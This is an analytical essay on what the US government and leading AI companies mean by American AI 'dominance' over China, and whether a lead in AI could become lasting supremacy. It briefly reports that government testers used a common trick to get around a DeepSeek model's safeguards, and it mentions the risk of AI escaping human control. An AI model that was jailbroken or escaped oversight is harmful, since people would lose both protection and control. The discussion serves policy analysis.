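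On October 4, Trump announced the force under a grander name, the "Super Intelligence Force". He gave it the job of coordinating federal work so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses the best humans in every field, though Trump seems to use it as another name for AI. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that the president had not said what powers the force would have.

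These statements all compare the United States with China. Trump allows that there may be some rules, but when he spoke to reporters in Ireland about the American lead, he said "I want to keep it that way", as Superville and Tang report. Keeping a lead is a lower standard than unchallenged dominance, because even a narrow lead would meet it. But he said both this and "whoever wins AI wins" in the same offhand answer at a golf tournament, so neither is strong evidence of what the government wants.

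### Do the texts contradict each other?

The United States government says it rejects global domination but seeks global dominance. These aims conflict less than their wording suggests because the two terms refer to different things. In the White House strategy, "domination" means the costly management of other countries' affairs, while "dominance" in the Action Plan means being ahead in a technology. A country can therefore stop policing the Middle East and still want the best AI models.

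The balance-of-power principle contains a more serious inconsistency. A balance normally restrains the strongest state along with the others, but the administration wants the United States to stay preeminent while preventing any other state from becoming dominant enough to threaten American interests. If Beijing adopted the same principle, it would have to oppose American dominance in AI.

The strategy is lopsided about dependence in the same way. It insists that the United States must never depend on an outside power for core components of its defence or economy, while the Action Plan calls for allies to build on American technology. The administration therefore regards dependence on foreign technology as a danger, but other countries' dependence on American technology as a benefit. This position is not contradictory, since states often want advantages that they would deny to others, but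 Washington cannot offer it as a general rule and expect other powers to accept it.

### Several powers on the map, one in technology?

A more sympathetic interpretation is that the administration accepts several great powers in territorial and military affairs but wants a single leader in technology. This explains the list of core interests well, and also how Rubio could call multipolarity normal in January and sign a plan for AI dominance in July.

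The administration expects a lead in AI to affect who controls territory. The White House strategy describes economic and technological preeminence as "the surest way to deter and prevent a large-scale military conflict". It lists AI among the technologies that will decide the future of military power, and calls for preserving "military overmatch" around Taiwan.

The strategy accepts that other powers exist and have influence, but it does not grant them regions of their own. It commits the United States to preventing regional domination by others "in some cases", and to building forces that can stop aggression anywhere along the island chain off China's coast. China could remain a pole, but it would not get the position in Asia that the United States claims in the Americas.

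### Is "dominance" a slogan for market share?

The administration often uses the word "dominance". Its strategy also promises "energy dominance", meaning cheap and abundant supplies and larger exports, and "financial sector dominance", meaning the most liquid and secure markets. "AI dominance" may be equally innocent, since few people take "energy dominance" to mean that the United States will command every other country through oil.

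The administration describes its goal in commercial terms. The Action Plan's opening paragraph ties victory to having the largest AI ecosystem, and the whole approach to allies depends on sales, which the administration has backed with a programme for exporting American AI. In his July 2025 statement, Rubio also hoped "that the world continues to run on American technology".

What the White House plan calls dominance is partly about sales and partly about keeping a rival weaker than it would otherwise be. A business that wanted only market share would not refuse to serve one of the world's largest markets. The plan treats denying compute to adversaries as a matter of national security, and it says the winner will gain military as well as economic benefits.

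The texts therefore best fit the view that the United States wants a world with several powers but one leader in technology, provided that view includes the leader expecting to use its position. The documents contain no plan to coerce every other state, but they are less open to sharing control of the rules. Both call for American standards to prevail worldwide, and neither offers China or anyone else a joint role in writing them. They are much easier to reconcile with a multipolar order of several sovereign great powers than with one in which several powers set the rules for AI together.

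### Where advisers and Congress disagree

The president's advisers have not publicly disagreed about whether America should lead, but they differ on what leading requires. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio warned in the Action Plan that powerful models might soon pose new risks of cyberattack and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They wanted government experts to test frontier models for these dangers. Trump's talk of a hoax concerned robots and the end of the world, so the two views are partly compatible, but the testers would have little to do if the president were the only guardrail.

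Vice President JD Vance sided with Trump in September. The plan quotes an earlier speech in Paris, in which Vance warned that onerous regulation would paralyse a promising technology. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, named the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force as the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer protection. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, listed Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as other members. An intelligence chief at the head of the force might suggest that Trump sees AI mainly as a security matter, but this is weak evidence while the force has no stated powers.

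The dispute in Congress that autumn was about domestic AI rules. Stan reports that the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, supported Trump's posts while Democrats called on Congress to act, and the news agency AFP described Congress as deadlocked. The aim of staying ahead of China has wider support. Sullivan, who served in the Biden administration, described many of its technology efforts as bipartisan. They included $52 billion for American chipmaking, on the condition that recipients not make investments in China that would harm American security. A change of party in Washington could bring stricter rules for AI companies, but it would probably not end the pursuit of a lead over China.

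### What evidence would settle the meaning?

The "sliding scale" included a rough number, and nothing has replaced it. The administration has published neither a target for America's share of AI exports nor a target for its lead over China in months. An export target would support the view that dominance is about the market, while a target for the lead over China would support the view that America wants to be the sole leader.

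Cases in which the government must choose between market share and its lead in AI are good evidence of which it values more. Selling advanced chips to China would increase American revenue and might keep Chinese developers on American hardware, but it would also help them catch up. A government that cared mostly about market share would sell, and one that cared mostly about its lead would refuse. If it sold one month and refused the next with no change in circumstances, its policy would look more like plain inconsistency.

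Washington's reaction to a Chinese model that matched the best American one would reveal just as much about its goals, particularly if most of the world kept buying American AI. Officials would regard the Chinese model as a defeat if they wanted the United States to be the only leader, but would have little to complain about if they wanted customers.

The hardest test would be an offer from Beijing, perhaps at a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping, to limit the most advanced AI on both sides while America was still ahead. If the American government wanted a secure lead, it could accept, provided it could verify that China was complying. It would have to refuse if it hoped to turn its lead into power over everyone else, because the agreement would stop it before it gained that power.

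## What do the leading AI companies say they want?

American AI companies have explained the purpose of a lead over China in more detail than the US government has. Anthropic has written the most about it, largely in essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wants democracies to gain a lead together and then offer other countries a place in their coalition. OpenAI wants a US-led international body that includes China, and Nvidia wants to sell its chips to as many countries as it can. Other great powers would keep much more independence under some of these plans than under others.

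### An "entente" of democracies

Most of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, concerns the diseases AI might cure and the growth it might bring to poor countries. Amodei was less hopeful about peace, and he saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict and is especially useful for propaganda and surveillance. He concluded that democracies must have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that they can "set the terms" on which it enters the world.

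Amodei called his plan an "entente strategy". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's history of the industry's lobbying, traces the term to a draft by the RAND Corporation. Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. As the carrot, it would offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off agreeing to "give up competing with democracies" and taking the benefits too.

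Under this bargain China would keep its borders and, at first, its government. But a state that stops competing rather than fight "a superior foe" has accepted someone else's terms, so China would no longer be a pole. Amodei also hoped democracies could use AI to open channels of information that autocracies could not block, which might gradually make those countries democratic.

In *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, Corr (2025) took the plan further. In Corr's version, China would receive the civilian benefits of AI only if it ended its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would bring about reform. Corr expected the democracies' advantage to be permanent, and approved. The physicist Max Tegmark rejected the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion* and wrote that others privately call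 it "hegemony" or "crush China". That is hearsay about unnamed people, but "hegemony" fairly describes a coalition that sets the terms and has the military strength to enforce them.

### Unipolar or bipolar

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones in some respects. Amodei responded with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have that many chips. If China got them too, he wrote, the world would be bipolar; otherwise only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, and the world would be unipolar, at least for a time.

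Amodei thought a bipolar world might not stay balanced. He argued that even if America and China had equally good AI, China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. Combined with its large industrial base, this could give China a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If he is right, a country that aims only for parity may lose, so seeking a lead is the cautious choice. But he offered little evidence for this, and a Chinese strategist could make the same argument about America by pointing to its chips, capital and allies.

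The forecast has not clearly proved right or wrong. Chinese companies have obtained enough chips, many of them rented or smuggled, to stay within months of the American frontier. So far this looks more like Amodei's bipolar world, though China is a much weaker pole than the United States. He thought a million chips might be too many to smuggle, and he may have been right. But he did not discuss renting chips abroad, which seems to have given Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling has.

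In a footnote, Amodei added that he did not want to deny China the scientific and medical benefits of AI, only to stop it from "gaining military dominance". This aim is narrower than the entente's, and a stable balance between two armed powers would satisfy it. But he favoured a unipolar world because he feared that the balance would tip towards China.

### A lead to "spend" on caution

A year later, Amodei wrote a sequel about the dangers of AI, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a 38-page essay published on January 26. Amodei argued that nobody could stop or even substantially slow AI, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. He proposed slowing the autocracies by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years. Democracies could then use some of their lead to build AI more carefully and still stay comfortably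 ahead. Eight months after the essay came out, he called for the industry to slow down.

This is the most modest reason he has given for a lead, since a buffer is meant to be used up. Rivals might have some reason to tolerate such a lead, because an AI disaster in America could hurt them too.

His other arguments in the essay are harder to fit with a world of several powers. He considered a balance in which competing states each had powerful AI and none could overpower the others. He wrote that each state could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to resist with. He compared this to the rival blocs in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A stable multipolar order would therefore not satisfy him if some of the powers were autocracies.

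That objection is serious because people who argue for a balance of power usually focus on the safety of states and overlook the people living in them. But acting on it means interfering a good deal in how other countries govern themselves. Amodei wanted a democratic coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" to contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also outlined, without quite endorsing, the view that autocracy will become unacceptable everywhere, much as feudalism became unworkable after the industrial revolution.

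He did not assume that democracies would behave well. His list of those most likely to use AI to seize power starts with the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He proposed that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries, and ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. Most of these limits protect a democracy's own citizens. To protect everyone else, he suggested an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, including some offensive uses of autonomous weapons. A leading power could still coerce others in many ways without breaking that taboo.

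### Two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, Anthropic said it wanted America and its allies to lead China in AI by 12 to 24 months. It thought they might "lock in" that lead if the US government tightened its controls on chips and stopped distillation. In this scenario, China doesn't match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, every frontier laboratory is in the United States, and Chinese companies can compete for customers only in a few autocracies. The lead also reinforces itself, because better AI attracts allies and talent, and a larger coalition has a larger market and more influence over the rules.

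In the alternative scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones in 2028. China adopts them in its economy and armed forces faster than America adopts its own, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries. Chinese models are already about that far behind, so Anthropic's bad outcome is close to the present situation, at least for the models. The good outcome would require the United States to widen its lead considerably.

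Anthropic worries about today's gap because each advance will matter more as models improve. It cites its own Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack by itself. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

Anthropic also argues that a close race makes AI less safe, because developers rush out products and governments hesitate to regulate. It doubts that Chinese labs would be more careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when they used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they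 will go best while America has a large advantage.

### The coalition of June 2026

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described how a coalition of democracies would work. Its members would freely share chips and chipmaking equipment with one another. They would adopt compatible safety rules, so that companies wouldn't have to meet a different set in each country. Their police and intelligence agencies would cooperate against terrorists and others who misuse AI. Members would try to spread AI's economic benefits faster, for example by harmonising the approval of new drugs, and would coordinate their policies if AI caused mass unemployment. They would also defend each other, jointly making enough drones, cyber defences and secure computing power, and sharing intelligence gathered with AI.

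Adversaries would get no chips or chipmaking equipment from any member. Amodei wants to make it "less and less attractive to be outside", and to make the disadvantages of staying out clear. Outsiders would get the benefits of AI more slowly than members and have no claim on the common defence, though he does not propose to withhold medicines or other products of AI from them.

To join the coalition, a country would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like those Amodei recommends for the United States. He wants courts, legislatures or senior officials to oversee autonomous weapons, and a ban on using fully autonomous ones at home. He would stop governments from buying personal data for mass surveillance and give anyone facing legal or regulatory action access to AI as good as the government's. Amodei complains that American law still lets the government buy data that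 people have shared with companies, so the United States would have to change its law to qualify for a coalition it would presumably lead. He does not explain who would decide whether a country qualified.

Each member would retain "full authority over its own affairs". The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and gradually admit other countries willing to meet its standards. "Ideally, the entire world would eventually join," Amodei writes. If some countries never did, the democracies would still be well placed to "contain and outcompete" regimes that remained committed to repression.

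Entry conditions that govern how a state may police its citizens and use its weapons are hard to reconcile with full authority. One defence is that countries often accept such conditions by choice. A member of the European Union follows common rules about its courts but remains sovereign, because it chose to join and can leave. This comparison is weaker the worse life outside the coalition would be. Amodei expects AI to become the dominant source of military and economic power, and thinks a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. If he is right, few governments could realistically refuse to join, even if membership were formally voluntary. If AI matters less than he expects, countries could decline and stay independent, but the coalition would also have less to offer them. Anthropic hopes for a lead of one to two years, shorter than the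 three in his comparison, so Beijing might have some room to hold out.

America's partners, such as France or Japan, might have a say in the coalition's rules, but they would still depend on American companies for the best AI. Amodei's list of things to share includes chips but not models, and in Anthropic's favourable scenario all the frontier laboratories are American.

### Is the lead meant to end?

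Amodei and Anthropic have written in support of both a temporary lead and a lasting one, sometimes within a paragraph of each other. In 2024, Amodei wanted democracies to have a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", but hoped they could "parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage". He thought this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the period when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. In 2025, he called it unclear "whether the unipolar world will last", then described a lead that might be "commanding and long-lasting". Anthropic supports a "safe, near-term lead" but also wants to "lock in" a lead, and in its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028.

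These statements are easier to reconcile if one separates the technical lead from the political settlement that Amodei wants it to produce. He can accept a short lead in AI, provided that democracies use it to set the terms of everyone else's access to the technology, and he wants those terms to last.

But even the technical lead might be hard to give up. Anthropic warns that the word "race" falsely implies a finish line, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". If the contest never ends, a near-term lead has to be won repeatedly. In these texts, neither Amodei nor the company names a point at which democracies would let an unreformed Chinese government catch up. The June coalition could end its rivalry with outsiders only once everyone had accepted its standards. Anthropic therefore seems to want democracies to remain predominant, with America's lead over China as the means. This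 leaves room for many sovereign states, but not for an autocratic great power with an equal say over AI.

### OpenAI and an American-led body that includes China

OpenAI used to talk about China mainly as a rival. In comments on the government's AI plan, quoted by Transformer, it mentioned China more than 30 times and wanted American-led AI to prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". But in May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Lehane argued that America could use its lead in AI to create this body. Anthropic would use the same lead to keep China out of the coalition until China met the standards.

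In July, Altman proposed an organisation that would govern the laboratories and guard against commercial pressure to race. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he based the idea on aviation safety rules, financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), set up in 1957 to police civilian nuclear energy. The IAEA is an encouraging precedent because the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it despite their hostility. But they kept building up their arsenals, so a similar agency for AI might do nothing to limit military competition.

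Altman became more insistent in September. In an interview, he said it would be "a wonderful accomplishment" if just the United States and China agreed on some shared standards and testing (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). Later that month, he told the United Nations Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

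OpenAI's own proposal was milder. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on September 21, has a section headed "The United States should lead". Governments would develop common ways to measure models' abilities, assess risks and judge safeguards, including for recursive self-improvement. But the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory pre-release review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*), and national governments would keep the power to decide. Voluntary standards would constrain OpenAI less than licences would. Yildirim asked whether Beijing would trust Washington to define standards for the world. Beijing would at least have less to fear from these standards than from Amodei's coalition, since countries could take part without changing how they govern themselves.

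In private, Altman seems to favour something stronger. Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) summarises a report by the technology news site The Information about a staff meeting that autumn. Altman preferred an agency like the IAEA, which would inspect models and impose safety limits once they passed a certain level of ability. He also mentioned merging the main laboratories, which he called the "Demis" plan, presumably after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He rejected a future in which one company got far enough ahead to stop all the others. But he told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while waiting for everyone to agree. The account comes from two unnamed people, so the details are uncertain, but it would explain why OpenAI keeps competing while it asks for limits.

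Altman's objection to one dominant company would apply just as well to one dominant country, though OpenAI has not said so. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI wrote that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". When discussing countries, they instead described each one's growing stake in having the most capable systems. But they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If all the leading states observed such a limit, it would be harder for any of them to gain overwhelming power over the rest.

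### Selling to everyone, or owning the technology

Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about what it means for America to win. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. David Sacks made a similar case as Trump's AI adviser. He thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own, and he defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Dominance in this sense means market share, which is the easiest kind to reconcile with several great powers, but it works only if AI remains mostly a business. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thinks AI will decide military power, replied in his January 2026 essay that Beijing will develop its own chips whatever America does, so selling it American ones would only help it in the meantime.

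Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI to armed forces, has described only two outcomes, in which either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. This leaves out the possibility that both sides will have good AI, as they do today. Karp said, "We have to dominate and set the rule of law," which comes close to a call for hegemony.

Meta and Microsoft have supported policies that would help American companies but imply little about how many great powers there should be. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Meta later funded the American Edge Project, a campaign group that makes the same argument against state AI laws. The Information Technology Industry Council, which represents Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, has opposed tighter export controls.

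Google is working with OpenAI and Anthropic on a standards body for frontier AI, which Huxiu reports could begin around the end of 2026. The companies disagree over whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. Merging the laboratories would be a much bigger step, and Altman's nickname for the idea is weak evidence that Hassabis wants it. Other countries would have a say in either arrangement only if their companies or governments could join.

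| Company | What American leadership would consist of | China's place | Compatible with several great powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | A lead of 12 to 24 months, held with other democracies | Outside until it accepts the coalition's standards | Only if China can afford to stay outside |
| **OpenAI** | Leadership of a body that sets common standards | Member | Yes |
| **Nvidia** | Sales of American technology worldwide | Customer | Yes |
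| **Palantir** | Ownership of AI and control of the rules | Adversary | No, if taken literally |

### Do the companies promote the race for profit?

Transformer presents much evidence that the companies have used fear of China to get what they want. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded this was only a sales pitch. Palantir and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, warned about China while lobbying for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

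The companies in these examples profited from the warnings, though some of the people who gave them may well have believed them. It is more suspicious that companies cite the same threat to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip sales, Nvidia cites it as a reason to permit them, and other companies cite it as a reason to avoid safety rules that Anthropic supports. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the argument's appeal in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

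Transformer also argues that the story is wrong about China. Beijing's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The government has also not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious national attempt to build superintelligence would require. Anthropic cites the same initiative as evidence of competition, because it regards adoption as one area in which countries compete. Both could be right, since China may be competing hard to use AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. That would weaken the case for America to rush to build it first, but AI could still make China's armed forces more dangerous.

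In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*, Michael Froman told Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission "all marketing". In his essays, Amodei answers such critics partly by criticising his own industry. He ranks AI companies among the threats to freedom, and says even simple restrictions have failed because "trillions of dollars per year" are at stake. He also rejects the idea that AI merely needs "better marketing", because he thinks people are right to worry about it.

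Anthropic supports rules that would cost it money. It wants independent testers to examine frontier models, including its own, and wants the government to have the power to block unsafe ones. Its filters against biological weapons already account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of its models. But a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one, and tighter chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Transformer's criticism of Anthropic is more credible because Transformer's main funder has close links to the company.

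Talk of a race can do harm even when it is sincere. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai that Samm Sacks attended, a Chinese participant pointed to the first line of the American government's AI plan, which describes a race for "global dominance", and said it made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

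## Could a lead in AI become lasting supremacy?

Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" both assume that better AI would give a country power over other countries. Chinese models are only three to ten months behind American ones, and in most technologies a lead of that size would decide very little. People who think AI is different usually argue in five steps:

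1. One country has better AI models than its rivals.
2. It uses those models to speed up its own AI research.
3. Its rivals have only weaker models to help them, so the gap widens.
4. It turns its better AI into stronger armed forces and a larger economy.
5. It becomes so strong that its rivals cannot reverse its position, even if they combine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the result a "decisive strategic advantage". Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, quotes his definition in its essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Under that definition, a country's advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", so no other country would be a pole.

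### The Gulf War comparison

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and detailed version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence to amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, each much smarter than their best human counterparts. He thought that if they worked on weapons, they might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

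Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had little or no advantage in numbers. But the coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, which he treats as a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 dead. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that "mere months" might be enough if progress is very fast.

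Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Swordsmen and Marines are more than four centuries apart, so AI would have to make military technology advance roughly 150 times faster, whereas Aschenbrenner's numbers imply a speed-up of between 7 and 30 times. To explain where such power might come from, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million AI geniuses, which could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone production and weapons research. The number of geniuses is a good measure of how much thinking the country could do, but not of how quickly it could build and test their designs.

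The Gulf War is also a poor example of one country gaining the power to dictate to another. Saddam Hussein lost badly but ruled Iraq for another twelve years, often in defiance of the United States, even though Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up better on computing and energy than on political coalitions. This is a reason to take Aschenbrenner's account of AI progress seriously, but a weaker reason to believe that a lead would bring supremacy, which depends largely on how other countries behave.

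### How a fixed delay can become a growing gap

A lead of a few months could matter if AI capability grows quickly. If capability grows sixfold a year and a follower is half a year behind on the same path, the leader is about 2.4 times as capable (the square root of six). Current estimates put China three to ten months behind, which would make the leader between 1.6 and 4.5 times as capable. These ratios would stay the same as long as the growth rate and the delay did not change.

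If AI speeds up its own development, so that doubling its capability also doubles its growth rate, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Capability then grows as 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. A follower d years behind has a capability of 1/(T − t + d), so the leader is 1 + d/(T − t) times as capable. With a delay of half a year, this ratio changes as follows.

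| Time left before T | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio | Ratio under steady sixfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 years** | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 2.4 |
| **1 year** | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| **0.25 years** | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 2.4 |
| **0.05 years** | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 2.4 |

If a rival always stays half a year behind the leader, the gap in their capabilities is small while progress is slow but becomes large once the leader's AI improves more in a month than it used to in a year.

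The calculation is a simplification. Nothing real grows to infinity, so progress must slow down before T. If the leader then reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches it half a year later and the ratio returns to one, so the leader's great superiority is temporary. The calculation also assumes that the follower has as much compute as the leader, which overstates China's position, and that it learns nothing from the leader, which understates it. A country whose AI is eleven times as capable also does not necessarily have an army eleven times as strong.

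### Is progress accelerating?

AI already does much of the work of AI research. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that models which could hardly program four years earlier now did most of the programming at the big AI developers. But research also requires experiments, which need chips. A laboratory with ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips could not run ten times as many experiments. The need for chips limits how far AI can speed up its own development, though it also favours the United States, which has far more of them.

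Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* notes that output per head in the most advanced countries has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up even as technology improved. It nevertheless concludes that economics gives no good reason to rule out growth above 30 percent a year this century. The argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, would let a country use its output to create more labour, which would then produce more output. Forethought finds this plausible but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

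The small gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence against acceleration. In the example, the leader is only 1.25 times ahead two years before T, a smaller lead than it would have under steady growth. Most published comparisons also measure the gap in months, which could stay the same while the difference in what the models can do grew quickly. A widening gap in how much useful research each country's AI can do would be better evidence of acceleration.

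### Copying, distillation and theft

Forethought thinks the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest is that others can copy discoveries the leader had to make itself. OpenAI's announcement of o1, a model that reasons before it answers, included a graph showing that performance rose with the computing power used. Forethought thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any model whose developer sells access to it, and take apart any chip or robot they can buy.

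Aschenbrenner worried about theft for the same reason. He expected American laboratories to develop algorithms that would give them as much advantage as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could easily steal the algorithms. The most important ideas might be explained in "a one-hour call". If China stole a model that could do AI research, it could start rapidly improving its own AI without first training such a model.

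Copying helps the follower a good deal by shortening its delay. If the delay in the example fell from six months to three, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2 at 0.25 years before T, and from 11 to 6 at 0.05 years. But to stay within a factor of two, the follower's delay must be no longer than the time left before T, so it would have to copy faster and faster. A stolen model would also be less useful to a country with too few chips to run many copies of it.

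Secrets might become easier to keep once AI does the research. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that humans would then not know the important ideas and so could not leak them, and that a less advanced country would struggle to hack a more advanced one. This is plausible for research methods, but it would not stop customers from distilling the models the leader sold.

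The leader could refuse to sell, but that would be expensive. Forethought gives the example of American AI telling German workers how to use German factories to build better robots. Both countries would gain, and American companies would compete to make such deals, but the robots and much of the knowledge of how to make them would end up in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales. Pursuing commercial dominance by selling AI to the whole world therefore makes it harder for a country to stay far enough ahead to coerce the others.

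### Does it matter who invents it?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power mainly by spreading through the economy. This takes decades, and the countries that do it best train large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to each industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the stronger chemical industry, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s, Japan led in important parts of the electronics industry, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But the United States put computers to wider use and stayed ahead.

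If AI follows the same pattern, being a few months ahead at the frontier will matter much less than how well each country uses AI over the following decades. A country with slightly worse models could come out ahead. Ding does not predict that China will, and has argued elsewhere that China is worse at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

AI might spread faster than electricity did because it can supply some of the skills that adoption requires. A factory owner in 1900 had to find someone who understood electric motors, but a capable enough AI could redesign the factory and write its software. People would still have to pay for new machines, change the rules and accept the risk of errors. Ding's argument is strong for the AI that companies use today but less certain for AI that could do almost any job.

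Early adoption could still produce large differences between countries. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) asks whether AI might bring about a second "Great Divergence", like the one in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. In the first divergence, Britain industrialised first, but Germany, the United States and Japan followed, and by 1914 there were several great powers. A second divergence could similarly widen the gap between AI powers and other countries while leaving more than one AI power.

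### From AGI to geopolitical power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. It concludes that building AGI would not automatically make either the United States or China dominant. The country that built it would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and might sometimes be unable to turn it into power.

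CNAS describes five ways in which AGI could affect the competition:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- misalignment or loss of control on a large scale
- political effects that follow from all this

AGI could also weaken the country that gets it first. That country would be running the most powerful AI, so it would probably suffer first if the AI escaped human control, and rapid job losses could cause unrest. People who argue that the lead would be decisive often count the gains and leave out these losses. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds an inconsistency of this kind in an essay that Amodei published in September. Amodei warned that AI might escape human control, but when he discussed China, he expected the same kind of AI to obey the state.

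The CNAS framework has four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it. A decisive advantage from AGI would have to arise while only one country had it. If the present gap between the two countries held, that phase would last less than a year. CNAS adds that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. The leader might then not realise it had an advantage until its rival had caught up.

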